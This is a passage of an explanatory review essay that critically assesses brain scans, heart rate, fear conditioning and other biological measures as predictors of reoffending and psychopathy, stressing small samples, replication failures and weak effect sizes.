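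The most useful predictor was blood flow in the right parietal lobe, which was lower in the reoffenders. Delfin and colleagues speculate that poor parietal function weakens self-control, but they point out that the frontal lobes are also heavily involved in self-control and that frontal blood flow made no apparent difference. Age may explain part of the finding, because right parietal blood flow was higher in older patients and the reoffenders were on average 12 years younger than the others. The model included age, but 44 patients are too few to cleanly separate the effect of age from that of blood flow.

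*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* includes the study by Delfin and colleagues among those showing that brain measures can raise accuracy to as much as 82%. But Delfin and colleagues advise against firm conclusions until someone replicates the result in a larger, independent sample.

### Convictions, cannabis and biology in Rotterdam

The Rotterdam study of 127 young men, which failed to reproduce the anterior cingulate result, gives the best comparison between biological measures and ordinary ones. The men were "multi-problem" young adults, with several difficulties such as debt or low income, drug use and a criminal record. The researchers sorted their predictors into groups and scored each group separately using a version of the AUC covering 30 months.

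On their own, the biological measures, which took a few minutes to record, predicted arrest about as well as past offenses and cannabis use together. Both sets of predictors scored 0.64 for any new offense, compared with 0.63 for questionnaires on aggression and psychopathic traits and 0.57 for age and ethnicity. For serious offenses, the biological measures scored 0.70, and past offenses and cannabis use scored 0.68.

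Much of that information overlapped, so adding the biological measures to all the other predictors raised the score by only 0.04 to 0.05. Only the number of past offenses remained a significant predictor of both outcomes.

The result for serious offenses is particularly fragile because the model had at least ten predictors and police arrested only 36 men for such offenses. That is fewer than four arrests per predictor, compared with about six in the 2013 New Mexico model.

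It is also unclear why low resting heart rate predicted serious offenses. The usual explanation is that under-aroused people are fearless or seek stimulation through aggression. But *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* (2021), a study of 127 men from the same program, found no link between psychopathy or aggression and the body's automatic control of functions such as heart rate.

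### Why accuracy shrinks as samples grow

All these studies are small, and small studies tend to overestimate effects. Suppose the real correlation between a brain measure and antisocial behavior is 0.10, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. In a study of 93 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, so the result can be significant only if chance at least doubles the real effect. With 25 people the threshold is about 0.40, and with 1,000 it is about 0.06. Since journals prefer significant results, the first published estimates are usually too high, and they fall when someone runs a larger study.

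In *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*, Klapwijk, van den Bos and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that the typical brain-imaging study had only an 8% chance of detecting a real effect. Any effect such a study does find is probably overestimated.

Marek and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects to correlate brain structure and resting activity with dozens of traits, including intelligence and psychiatric symptoms. In their main sample of 3,928 American children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that was replicated in a second sample was 0.16. If half of a group reoffended, a marker that had a correlation of 0.16 with reoffending would have an AUC of about 0.59.

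In samples of 25 people drawn from the same data, chance alone could move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two research teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same brain measure. Even in samples of 1,000, half of the statistically significant correlations were at least twice their real size.

Machine-learning models, which combine many brain measures, did better, but their average correlation with the trait also fell, from 0.46 in the people used to build them to 0.17 in new people. Models also predicted psychiatric symptoms less accurately than they predicted intelligence, which suggests that antisocial behavior may be hard to predict too.

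In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) objected that the drop from 0.46 to 0.17 was mostly avoidable. (Wager also coauthored the brain-age study.) Marek and colleagues had scored each model on the same people used to build it, which inflated the scores, and cross-validation removes that inflation. With cross-validation and a different algorithm, Spisak and colleagues got results that replicated with 75 to 500 people for five of the six traits they tried. Age was among the easiest, needing no more than 150 people. It is therefore unsurprising that a brain-age model estimates age well, and this doesn't guarantee that the same scans can predict arrests.

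In a reply, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on a larger and more varied group of children. Only 31% of the 64 brain-trait pairs replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500 and none with 75. They also argued that cross-validation isn't enough on its own, because researchers keep adjusting their models until the cross-validated score looks good. In a competition to detect autism from brain scans, cross-validated scores improved the longer teams worked with the data, but the models with the best scores did worse on data the teams had never seen.

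Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues also point out that a properly tested model should become more accurate with more people, because it has more data to learn from. But published accuracies mostly fall as samples grow, which is strong evidence that overfitting and selective publication have inflated the results of small studies.

Researchers still disagree about how many people a brain-wide association study needs. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, argue that the resampling method used to estimate this number is biased. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, propose better study design as well as larger samples. Marek and colleagues accept that small studies can work when they track changes within the same person or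 examine the effects of an injury or treatment.

None of these analyses used rearrest as the outcome, and prisoners differ from the volunteers in large scanning projects, so a marker of offending could be stronger than the correlations Marek and colleagues found. But even Spisak and colleagues, who are more optimistic, calculate that a model explaining 1% of the variation in a trait needs about 800 people for a reliable replication, and one explaining 2% needs about 400. The brain-age, Swedish and Rotterdam studies had 93, 44 and 127 people. As expected of a finding from a small sample, the anterior cingulate marker was significant in the original 96 men but not in the 127 Rotterdam men or the 213 new prisoners Allen tested.

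Forecasts without brain scans have the same problem. The largest rearrest model in the review by Watts and colleagues used data from 2,100 offenders with mental health records. It had an AUC of 0.67 when its developers tested it on the fifth of the group that they had set aside. That is lower than the 0.81 from the 44 Swedish patients, but probably more trustworthy.

### Conduct problems in American children

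*Machine learning prediction of conduct problems in children* (Berluti, Amormino and colleagues, 2025) has the sample size that the offender studies lacked. It used data on 3,517 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which also supplied Marek and colleagues' main sample. The children were 9 or 10 at the start, and the researchers tried to predict which of them would have conduct problems, such as aggression and serious rule-breaking, one, two and three years later.

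A random forest with 39 predictors had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, but brain measures contributed almost nothing. The predictors' importance scores add up to 1. For the first year, kind and helpful behavior scored 0.212, while the 13 brain measures together scored about 0.03. A version with only ten predictors, none of them from a scan, did practically as well as the full model.

Berluti and colleagues also report a "brain-based" model with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94. Besides brain measures, the model included the children's conduct problems at the start of the study and details such as the scanner and the research site. By the researchers' importance scores, the brain measures accounted for only about a fifth of the model's first-year predictions. Its accuracy probably came mostly from the children's existing behavior.

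The very high AUCs also call for caution. Only about 6% of the children had conduct problems in any one year, so the researchers rebalanced the data with a program that creates artificial cases of the rarer group and removes ambiguous cases. The published accuracy figures are consistent with each other only if about half of the test cases had conduct problems, which suggests that the test data also came from the rebalanced set. An artificial case can closely resemble the real children used to make it, so the test was too easy if some of those children were in the training data. The balanced test data also inflate the model's positive predictive value, which would be much lower in an ordinary school.

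The researchers used tenfold cross-validation but had no outside sample, and they recommend testing the model on other groups, including children in clinics. They also acknowledge that the model doesn't separate new conduct problems from existing ones. Parents reported both the outcome and several of the best predictors.

Prediction models in psychiatry often go untested on outside data. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) describes a review of brain-imaging models in which external validation was rare and no study had checked calibration. Models that are tested this way can fail, even on tasks far simpler than forecasting violence. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* (2025) used EEG to detect whether people were looking at pictures of pain, and its model did no better than chance in external validation.

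## Resting heart rate in Swedish conscripts and fear conditioning in Mauritian children

Heart rate and skin conductance are easy enough to measure in thousands of people, though both require a body, which a brain emulation might lack. For decades the Swedish military examined nearly every 18-year-old man in the country, and researchers in Mauritius tested almost 1,800 three-year-olds. These two cohorts provide the strongest evidence that bodily measures taken early in life correlate with later crime, though in both, the later offenders differed only slightly from everyone else.

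### A slow pulse and violent convictions

Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2015), in *Resting heart rate and violent criminality*, linked the military's records to Sweden's national crime register. At the conscription assessment, staff measured each man's heart rate and blood pressure after he had lain down for five to ten minutes. The researchers had usable heart rates for 710,264 men born between 1958 and 1991, just under half of those they wanted to study, largely because the military's records have almost no heart rates for 1984 to 1993. Over an average follow-up of 18 years, courts convicted 40,093 of the men of a violent crime, a category that included assault, homicide, threats, robbery, arson and sexual crimes.

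The researchers divided the men into fifths by heart rate. The lowest fifth had 60 beats per minute or fewer, and the highest had 83 or more. The table gives hazard ratios for the lowest fifth compared with the highest, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Adjusted for | Violent crime | Accidental injury |
|---|---|---|
| Years of birth and conscription | 1.24 (1.20 to 1.28) | 1.36 (1.34 to 1.38) |
| Also body size and diastolic blood pressure | 1.28 (1.23 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.35 to 1.39) |
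| Also IQ, psychiatric disorders and family's social class | 1.39 (1.35 to 1.44) | 1.39 (1.38 to 1.41) |
| Also physical fitness (572,610 men) | 1.49 (1.44 to 1.55) | 1.31 (1.29 to 1.33) |

The link between a slow pulse and violence grew as the researchers adjusted for more factors, as the anterior cingulate effect did in New Mexico, but the reason is clearer here. Men with slow pulses were fitter, scored slightly higher on the IQ test, had fewer psychiatric diagnoses and were less likely to come from working-class homes. These advantages mostly go with less crime, so they hid part of the link before the adjustment.

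A slow pulse was more strongly related to violence that led to custody (fully adjusted ratio of 1.67) than to less serious violence (1.42). It had no clear relation to sexual crimes among men with no other violent conviction. Earlier recorded crime doesn't explain the results, because they held when the researchers excluded men convicted before the assessment.

Latvala and colleagues also reasoned that if a slow pulse reflects fearlessness or a taste for excitement, men with slow pulses should get hurt more often. The fifth of men with the slowest pulses had 249 accidental injuries or deaths per 10,000 men per year, compared with 176 in the fifth with the fastest. They were also assaulted more often. When the analysis adjusted only for birth and conscription years, a slow pulse was linked more strongly to accidents than to violence. A slow pulse may therefore indicate a general tendency to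 take risks, and using it to find violent men would also pick out many who are mainly a danger to themselves.

The absolute differences are small. Among the men with the slowest pulses, 5.8% (7,634 of 132,595) were convicted of a violent crime, compared with 5.1% (7,074 of 139,511) of those with the fastest. These percentages slightly understate the gap, because the men with slow pulses were followed for about two years less. At the observed rates of 34 and 27 convictions per 10,000 men per year, about 6.0% of the first group and 4.8% of the second would have a violent conviction after 18 years, a difference of 12 men in every 1,000.

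Low resting heart rate is close to useless by itself for predicting violent convictions. The fifth of men with the lowest heart rates included 19.0% of the men with violent convictions and 18.7% of all the men, so picking the same number at random would have found almost as many offenders. The AUC for heart rate alone, calculated from the rates in all five groups, is about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Because violent convictions are rare, about 94% of the men flagged for a low heart rate would have no violent conviction.

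The link between low resting heart rate and violence seems weaker among people who already have convictions, the group parole boards deal with. *Low autonomic arousal as a risk factor for reoffending* covers 407,533 convicted Swedish men and gives a fully adjusted hazard ratio of 1.23 for violent reoffending in men with low resting heart rates compared with men with high ones.

### Learning to fear a tone at age three

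Fear conditioning means learning that a neutral signal warns of something unpleasant. Skin conductance rises when a child expects something unpleasant, so researchers can use it to test fear conditioning in children too young to describe their feelings.

*Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (Gao, Raine and colleagues, 2010) used a test given to 1,795 children born in two Mauritian towns in 1969 and 1970. Each child heard 12 tones, nine high and three low. A loud, unpleasant mix of white noise and metal jangling in a tin can followed about two thirds of the high tones and none of the low ones. Electrodes on two fingers recorded skin conductance one to three seconds after each tone began, several seconds before any noise was due, so the response measured what the child expected. A child who had learned the pattern should have responded more to the high tones than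 to the low ones. The researchers compared responses to the three low tones with responses to three high tones played close to them.

Twenty years later, the researchers searched court records for property, drug, violent and serious driving offenses. They found convictions for 137 members of the cohort, all but six of them male. They matched each offender with two cohort members who had no record, were of the same sex and ethnic group, and had a similar social adversity score. That score counted nine disadvantages, such as uneducated parents, a teenage mother or an overcrowded home.

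The 274 comparison children had responded more strongly to the warning tone than to the safe one (p = 0.005), but the future offenders had not. The difference between the groups was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.033).

The study compared group averages, and its published statistics imply a gap of about 0.22 standard deviations, or an AUC of roughly 0.56. If the children's scores followed a bell curve, about 57% of the comparison children and 48% of the future offenders responded more to the warning tone. Many law-abiding people would therefore have failed the test as toddlers. In ABC News' *'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals* (2009), Gao said that many people with poor conditioning never become criminals and that some criminals conditioned normally. Some newspapers made the result sound far stronger. The Independent's *Fearless kids more likely to be adult criminals*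 reported that none of the offenders had shown a normal fear response at age three.

The outcome was any conviction, and the researchers did not analyze violence separately. They warned that no single biological marker can predict crime. In an accompanying editorial, *Born to Be Criminal?*, Sterzer (2010) agreed that such markers apply only to groups and are far too imprecise for screening individuals.

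### Fear, boredom or a bad childhood

One of several proposed explanations for these links is the fearlessness theory, which holds that a military examination or a strange laboratory is mildly stressful, so a slow pulse there is a sign of low fear. People with little fear worry less about punishment and learn less from it. The Mauritian result fits this theory well. So does an earlier study cited by Glenn and Raine in *Neurocriminology*, in which antisocial 15-year-olds who had no criminal record by age 29 showed better fear conditioning than those who became offenders, and better than other people without a record. Gao and colleagues trace poor conditioning to the amygdala, but nobody scanned the children's brains.

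The stimulation-seeking theory holds that low arousal is unpleasant, so people with slow pulses might pick fights, steal or drive too fast because the excitement makes them feel better. The Swedish accident figures fit both theories, and Latvala and colleagues accept that their data cannot show which is right. *Role of Triarchic Traits in Relations of Early Resting Heart Rate* says that earlier research often treated the two as the same thing.

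Measuring heart rate in everyday life can help separate the two theories. If fearlessness explains the link, it should be clearest when people are under stress, whereas the stimulation-seeking theory predicts a slow pulse at home too. *Physical and mental health in adolescence* used fitness trackers to measure the resting heart rates of about 4,500 American adolescents and found no significant relation with problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. The slight trend was toward a faster pulse in those with more problems. That favors fearlessness over stimulation seeking, but the result would be the same if there were no general link to explain.

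Another possibility is that the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs, responds weakly to everything. The Swedish men in the lowest fifth for systolic blood pressure had a 38% higher rate of violent crime than those in the highest, so the link isn't limited to heart rate. But in Mauritius, the future offenders' skin responses were not significantly weaker overall and only failed to differ between the two tones. *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* also counts against this idea, because its data were roughly 10 to 20 times more likely if there was no relation than if there was one.

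Some researchers think the problem is attention. In the best-known early experiment on fear in psychopathy, David Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks, and psychopathic people sweated less while they waited. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* describes a rival explanation, that they respond weakly because they don't process the warning properly. A three-year-old could also respond weakly because they weren't paying attention to the tones.

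Upbringing could also cause both poor conditioning and crime. Sterzer points out that by age three, a child's surroundings have had three years to act, or longer counting the womb. The Mauritian study did not measure parenting or the mother's stress, and its adversity score did not cover abuse or neglect. *Reduced discrimination between signals of danger and safety but not overgeneralization* tested about 1,400 healthy adults and found that those who had experienced childhood adversity distinguished slightly less between danger and safety signals. This suggests that a harsh childhood might weaken conditioning. If it also leads to crime, poor conditioning and crime would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

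### Whether a slow heart causes crime

The newest genetic evidence is against a direct effect of heart rate on antisocial behavior. Karwatowska, Frach and colleagues (2023), in *Resting heart rate and antisocial behaviour*, used Mendelian randomization, which treats the roughly random inheritance of gene variants as a natural experiment. Some variants slightly slow the heart. If a slow heart caused antisocial behavior, people who inherited more of these variants should be more antisocial on average.

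The researchers took 278 genetic variants that a study of 458,835 people had linked to heart rate, and looked up how they related to antisocial behavior in a separate study of 85,359 people. The estimated effect of heart rate on antisocial behavior was almost exactly zero (p = 0.84). As a check, they applied the same method to heart rate variability, which heart rate should affect, and detected that effect.

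This doesn't rule out an effect on serious violence. The measure of antisocial behavior combined violent crime with much milder conduct, and the heart rates came from older adults, whereas the theories are mostly about young people.

Karwatowska and colleagues also describe two studies of relatives, one of twins aged 9 to 14 and one of Swedish men. Each concluded that genes that affect both heart rate and antisocial behavior explained the whole link. Comparing relatives is useful because they share many genes and often a home. If a brother with a slower pulse is no more likely to offend than the other, something they share probably explains the link in the wider population. The comparison is imperfect because full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

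The 2023 analysis did not find that genetic overlap either, estimating a genetic correlation of 0.06 that was not statistically significant. Karwatowska and colleagues note that their method captures only common gene variants, so rarer ones could still explain the results in families. The three studies' findings differ on shared genes, but all indicate that a low resting heart rate probably doesn't cause crime by itself.

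The genetic results matter more for treatment than for prediction, because they suggest that speeding up the heart with a drug would not make anyone less violent.

### Women and shrinking effects

Most of this evidence comes from men. In *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending*, Oskarsson, Andersson and colleagues (2024) studied 12,499 Swedish women who had volunteered for conscription. Women with the slowest pulses had a 35% higher rate of convictions than those with the fastest, but the differences across all five heart-rate groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Only 84 of the women had a violent conviction, so the hazard ratio for violence was estimated at 1.72 but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 4.10.

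The researchers also counted convictions from age 15, many of which came before the women's heart rates were recorded. When they counted only later convictions, they lost more than half of the cases and the result was no longer significant. The volunteers also differed from other Swedish women, with fewer convictions and 41% more accidental injuries.

Murray, Hallal and colleagues (2016), in *Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence*, followed a Brazilian birth cohort of both sexes and measured heart rate at 11, 15 and 18. According to Oskarsson and colleagues, only the measurement at 18 was related to crime in the women. Murray and colleagues also measured crime at 18, so this was a correlation rather than a prediction of later crime. There is little good evidence that heart rate predicts crime in women.

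Women have faster resting pulses than men and commit fewer crimes, so some researchers think heart rate might help explain the sex difference in crime. Penn Today's *Lower heart rate leads to higher rates of crime, reports Penn study* describes an analysis of the Mauritian cohort in which heart rate accounted for 5% to 17% of that difference.

The average effect across all studies has shrunk as evidence has accumulated. Oskarsson and colleagues list the main meta-analyses. The two from 2004 found a gap in heart rate between antisocial people and others of about 0.4 standard deviations, and the two newest found gaps of 0.20 and 0.17. A gap of 0.17 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55.

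Even 0.17 may be too high. Karwatowska and colleagues point out that 61% of the studies in the most recent meta-analysis had fewer than 100 participants, and that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. In another meta-analysis, about nine in ten studies measured heart rate and behavior at the same time, and more than three quarters of the results were not adjusted for other factors.

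### Seventy right with biology, seven without

A weak marker could still be useful if adding it to ordinary predictors improved the predictions. de Ruigh, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021) reported a very large improvement of this kind in *Using the biopsychosocial model for identifying subgroups of detained juveniles*. They studied 223 young men in Dutch juvenile institutions and tried to predict whether each would have no new conviction, a nonviolent one or a violent one within a year of release.

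The predictors that the researchers call "neurobiological" were all measured outside the brain. The researchers recorded heart rate and two signs of how the nervous system controls it, at rest and during emotional film clips, and tested saliva for the hormones cortisol and testosterone. The ordinary predictors included age, drug use, criminal friends, childhood trauma and psychopathic traits, but not past convictions.

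Their model sorted the young men into three groups using the ordinary predictors, then let the biological measures predict reoffending differently in each group. They tested it on another 76 young men from the same institutions.

| Actual outcome | Number of men | Correct with biology | Correct without biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new conviction | 53 | 51 | 0 |
| Nonviolent conviction | 17 | 13 | 2 |
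| Violent conviction | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 76 | 70 | 7 |

De Ruigh and colleagues conclude that the biological measures add value. But the comparison model got only seven of 76 right, a sign that something was wrong with it. It predicted that all the young men would reoffend, when 53 did not, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 53 times. The researchers may have removed the biological measures without properly refitting the rest of the model. Whatever the cause, the difference between 70 and seven correct predictions can't be a measure of how much a pulse and a saliva sample improve accuracy.

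The 70 correct forecasts are 17 more than the simple guess got right, but the outcomes are doubtful. The researchers had left these 76 men out of the main analysis because too little time had passed to tell reliably who had reoffended. Some of the 53 may have committed crimes that had not yet reached the register. Only six men had a violent conviction, so the perfect score for violence is weak evidence.

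The model was also very complicated for its sample, with 90 adjustable values fitted to 223 people. Two of the five statistics used to choose the number of groups favored one group instead of three. Some of the biological effects also changed direction between groups. For example, staying out of trouble was associated with higher cortisol in one group and lower cortisol in another. These reversals could reflect real differences between kinds of offenders, but overfitting can also produce them.

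De Ruigh and colleagues call the model preliminary and want a larger study before anyone uses it. Until then, the small gain in the Rotterdam study is a better guide to what such measures add, because that study's comparison model worked and included past offenses.

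## The search for a brain signature of psychopathy

In 2006 Kiehl proposed a broader theory, that psychopathy reflects faults in the paralimbic system, a ring of connected brain regions that handle emotion and self-control. These regions include the anterior cingulate, the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. Two decades of scanning have produced little consistent evidence for this paralimbic hypothesis. If it were right, a scan might identify psychopathy without an interview or a criminal record, and a manipulative person would find the result harder to fake. Kiehl has already presented the idea in court, at the murderer Brian Dugan's death penalty hearing.

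### Patients with frontal damage

The hypothesis grew partly out of cases of brain injury. The most famous is that of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who suffered extensive damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in an accident. According to some reports, he had been dependable but became impulsive, irresponsible and disrespectful. A century later, doctors called the changes that typically follow such damage "pseudopsychopathy".

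Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, summarize later evidence that patients with ventromedial damage and people with psychopathy perform similarly on tests of impulsivity, moral judgment, economic choices and the ability to stop making a response that is no longer rewarded. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate, who are rare, often have trouble empathizing and noticing their own mistakes.

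Brain injuries are better evidence of cause than scans of prisoners, because the person's conduct changed after the damage. *Study Finds Link Between Brain Injury And Criminal Behavior* (Kelley, 2025) describes research that linked crime to damage in one pathway of nerve fibers. Such findings suggest that an injury can contribute to crime in some people, but they don't show that people who have been callous since childhood have an abnormality in the same place.

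The resemblance is also incomplete. Kiehl acknowledged in 2006 that patients with damage to these regions rarely show the full set of psychopathic traits, and the reports about Gage are anecdotal. *Brain damage linked to "pseudopsychopathy" may not reduce the will to empathize* (Dolan, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which patients with ventromedial damage chose tasks that called for empathy as often as healthy adults did. They seemed willing to empathize, even if they did it badly in daily life, whereas indifference to others is central to psychopathy.

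### Counting null results in the frontal lobes

Deming and colleagues checked the frontal part of the theory against 101 MRI studies of adults, 77 of brain activity and 24 of gray matter. They looked at the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which sits higher in the brain and is active when people think about themselves or others.

They counted statistical tests, and one study could contain many. For example, a study that related activity during two tasks to total psychopathy, callous traits and antisocial traits would contribute six tests for each region. Two coders classified each test by whether more psychopathy was associated with less activity or gray matter, with more, or with no statistically significant difference (a null result). Of the 1,573 tests, 85.4% were null.

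This method gives some studies far more weight than others. One study of lying had only 16 participants but contributed 150 tests, nearly a tenth of the total, and all of them were null. Without that study, about 84% of the tests would still be null.

Small studies often miss real effects, so Deming and colleagues also compared the smallest third of the studies with the largest third. The small studies of brain activity averaged about 23 people and the large ones about 120. For gray matter, the averages were about 35 and 190.

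| Region | Measure | Null tests, smallest studies | Null tests, largest studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal | Activity | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Anterior cingulate | Activity | 90.9% | 77.1% |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal | Activity | 93.5% | 77.1% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal | Gray matter | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Anterior cingulate | Gray matter | 100% | 86.5% |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal | Gray matter | 91.7% | 96.7% |

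The larger studies of brain activity had fewer null results, as expected if some of the effects were real. But their significant results went in both directions. Among the largest studies that related anterior cingulate activity to total psychopathy, 40% found at least one decrease and 35% found at least one increase.

### Why a count differs from a meta-analysis

Counting null results can hide a weak but real effect. Suppose psychopathy had a true correlation of 0.10 with activity in some region. A study of 62 people, the average size in the activity studies, would miss it 88% of the time. Most tests would then be null, but a meta-analysis that averaged the effect sizes would detect the correlation if it included enough people. The 85.4% figure therefore does not prove that the frontal lobes are normal in psychopathy.

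The direction of the significant results is more damaging to the hypothesis. If the true correlation were 0.10, only about one in 40 of them would point the opposite way. The tables in the review list 143 decreases and 86 increases. Chance alone would produce about 79 significant results, so some of these 229 may reflect real effects. Some effects could differ in direction by task, since a person might react weakly to frightened faces and strongly to rewards. But researchers may also have reported their most striking comparisons, and a marker that goes up in one study and down in the next can't be used to identify anyone.

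The results were also scattered across the brain. Deming and colleagues mapped 113 points where researchers had found the strongest link between activity and total psychopathy. Only 47 lay mainly inside the region the original researchers had named. Some were in white matter, the brain's wiring, where it is unclear what a blood-oxygen signal means.

In these data, the gray matter results support the hypothesis best. Of the tests that used total psychopathy scores, 26 found decreases, three found increases and 96 had null results. However, more than half of the decreases were in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where 32% of all studies but only 12.5% of the largest ones found a decrease. The effect may therefore come from the small-study inflation that also affects brain-age and machine-learning research.

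Ideally, someone would average the effect sizes from all 101 studies. This is hard because papers on brain activity often report only the locations where an effect passed the significance threshold. Most meta-analyses in the field pool those locations instead, so they leave out tests with no significant effect.

*Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) pooled 460 locations from 25 studies in this way. Psychopathy was associated with lower activity in part of the anterior cingulate and higher activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Deming and Koenigs later helped write the 2024 review, which notes that their meta-analysis excluded studies of regions chosen in advance. Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, found lower activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala,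 the opposite result for both regions.

### The amygdala

The amygdala is more central to the theory than the dorsomedial cortex, because it helps people learn from fear and recognize it in others. Philip Deming, Mickela Heilicher and Michael Koenigs reviewed the evidence in *How reliable are amygdala findings in psychopathy?* (2022). At least 76.5% of the results were null, for both volume and activity. The later frontal review used the same method of comparing the smallest third of studies with the largest third.

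As with the frontal lobes, there could be a weak effect even though three in four results were null. But so many null results rule out the large, consistent abnormality that a diagnostic scan would need to detect.

Researchers who do find differences in the amygdala don't agree on where they are. *Cortex and amygdala morphology in psychopathy* (Boccardi, Frisoni and colleagues, 2011) compared 26 violent offenders with psychopathy to matched controls. The offenders had up to 30% less tissue in the basolateral nucleus of the amygdala, but their central and lateral nuclei were 10% to 30% larger. A 2026 study of homicide suspects found reductions in all three nuclei.

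### Why some researchers still see a pattern

Other reviewers of much of the same literature reached a more favorable conclusion. Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues (2020) reviewed 118 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* and concluded that psychopathy is associated with abnormalities in limbic and paralimbic regions, although they described the individual results as heterogeneous. They summarized the findings in words instead of counting or averaging them, so their conclusion depends heavily on how much weight they gave to null results.

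Reviewers have tended to leave out null results. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava et al., 2021) found that about 64% of the findings in the original structural scanning studies were null, but that reviews of those studies reported far fewer nulls. The null share rose to 67% when Jalava and colleagues excluded exploratory studies, which counts against the defense that the missing nulls came from exploratory scans of regions with no connection to the theory. Nautilus' *What we still get wrong about psychopaths* argues that the omissions would have misled courts and forensic staff who conscientiously read the reviews, whether the reviewers spun the evidence or made honest mistakes.

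A better defense of the hypothesis is that psychopathy may be several conditions under one name. The PCL-R has 20 items scored from 0 to 2, and no single item is required for a high score. Two men can both score 30 and still have opposite scores, 0 and 2, on ten of the items. If their brains differ from other people's in different ways, averaging their results could cancel out both differences. Deming and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also consider a simpler explanation, that psychopathy has no consistent brain profile, in which case sorting people into better groups would not reveal one.

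They also suggest looking at how large brain networks interact, rather than at single regions. Several studies have linked psychopathy to altered communication between the default mode network, which is most active when people aren't focused on the outside world, and the salience network, which picks out what deserves attention. The 2024 count excluded studies of this kind, so it isn't evidence against their findings.

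Tests of empathy are another possible exception, because they produced fewer null results than other tasks. But only ten studies used them to examine the ventromedial cortex, and three of the studies with significant results came from one research group and probably shared participants. In the anterior cingulate, studies that used empathy tasks were as likely to find a decrease as an increase.

PsyPost's *Neuroscientists have pinpointed a potential biological signature for psychopathy* describes a 2026 project on cortical thickness that reviewed 29 earlier studies and then scanned men convicted of violence against their partners. Ángel Romero-Martínez, one of the project's authors, hopes that combining scans with psychological tests will give forensic staff more accurate profiles. A link between psychopathic traits and cortical thickness cannot show whether scans improve accuracy beyond the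 tests alone, which is a question of incremental validity.

### A retraction and conflicting brain volumes

One of the larger studies of psychopathy and brain structure turned out to be wrong. In *Affective and interpersonal psychopathic traits associated with reduced corpus callosum volume*, Anderson, Maurer and colleagues (2018), including Kiehl and Koenigs, measured the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain, in 495 imprisoned men. They reported that all five parts of the band were smaller in men with more psychopathic traits, mainly the callous traits of factor 1, and that drug use, age, IQ and total brain size did not explain the difference.

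Four months later, *Psychological Medicine* retracted the paper at the request of Anderson and colleagues. The effects did not hold when they reanalyzed the data with the correct volume measures. The journal did not say how the wrong measures had got into the analysis. The study had a large sample and careful statistical controls, but these can't protect a result from faulty data.

More recent findings on brain volume conflict with older ones. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2025) linked psychopathy to a smaller brain overall. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Structure Differences Linked to Antisocial Traits in Psychopathy*, the researchers also found reductions in the basal ganglia, thalamus, brainstem, cerebellum and orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes). These reductions were linked mainly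 to factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial conduct. Links to factor 1 were weaker and less consistent.

Earlier studies often found the opposite. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* lists 22 frontal locations where researchers had linked factor 2 scores to gray matter, and in all of them higher scores went with more gray matter. Tables compiled by Deming and colleagues similarly show seven increases and no decreases for antisocial traits. *Increased Volume of the Striatum in Psychopathic Individuals* (2010) found that the striatum, the main part of the basal ganglia, was larger in 22 psychopathic people than in 22 others.

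Even if the 2025 result is correct, a scan that tracks factor 2 may add little information to a criminal record. A brain measure used for screening would most need to detect the callous traits, which are easier to hide.

### Conduct disorder in young people

Studies of young people avoid some of the effects of long prison terms and decades of drug use. The largest comes from ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans from many research groups. In 2024 its researchers compared nearly 1,200 young people who had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking, with about 1,250 who did not. On average, those with the disorder had less cortical surface area, both in total and in 26 of 34 regions, and a smaller amygdala, hippocampus and thalamus.

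With so many participants, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they were small and covered most of the cortex. That looks more like a slight difference in general brain development than a fault in one ring of emotional regions. Conduct disorder is also a much broader category than psychopathy, and many young people with it are not callous.

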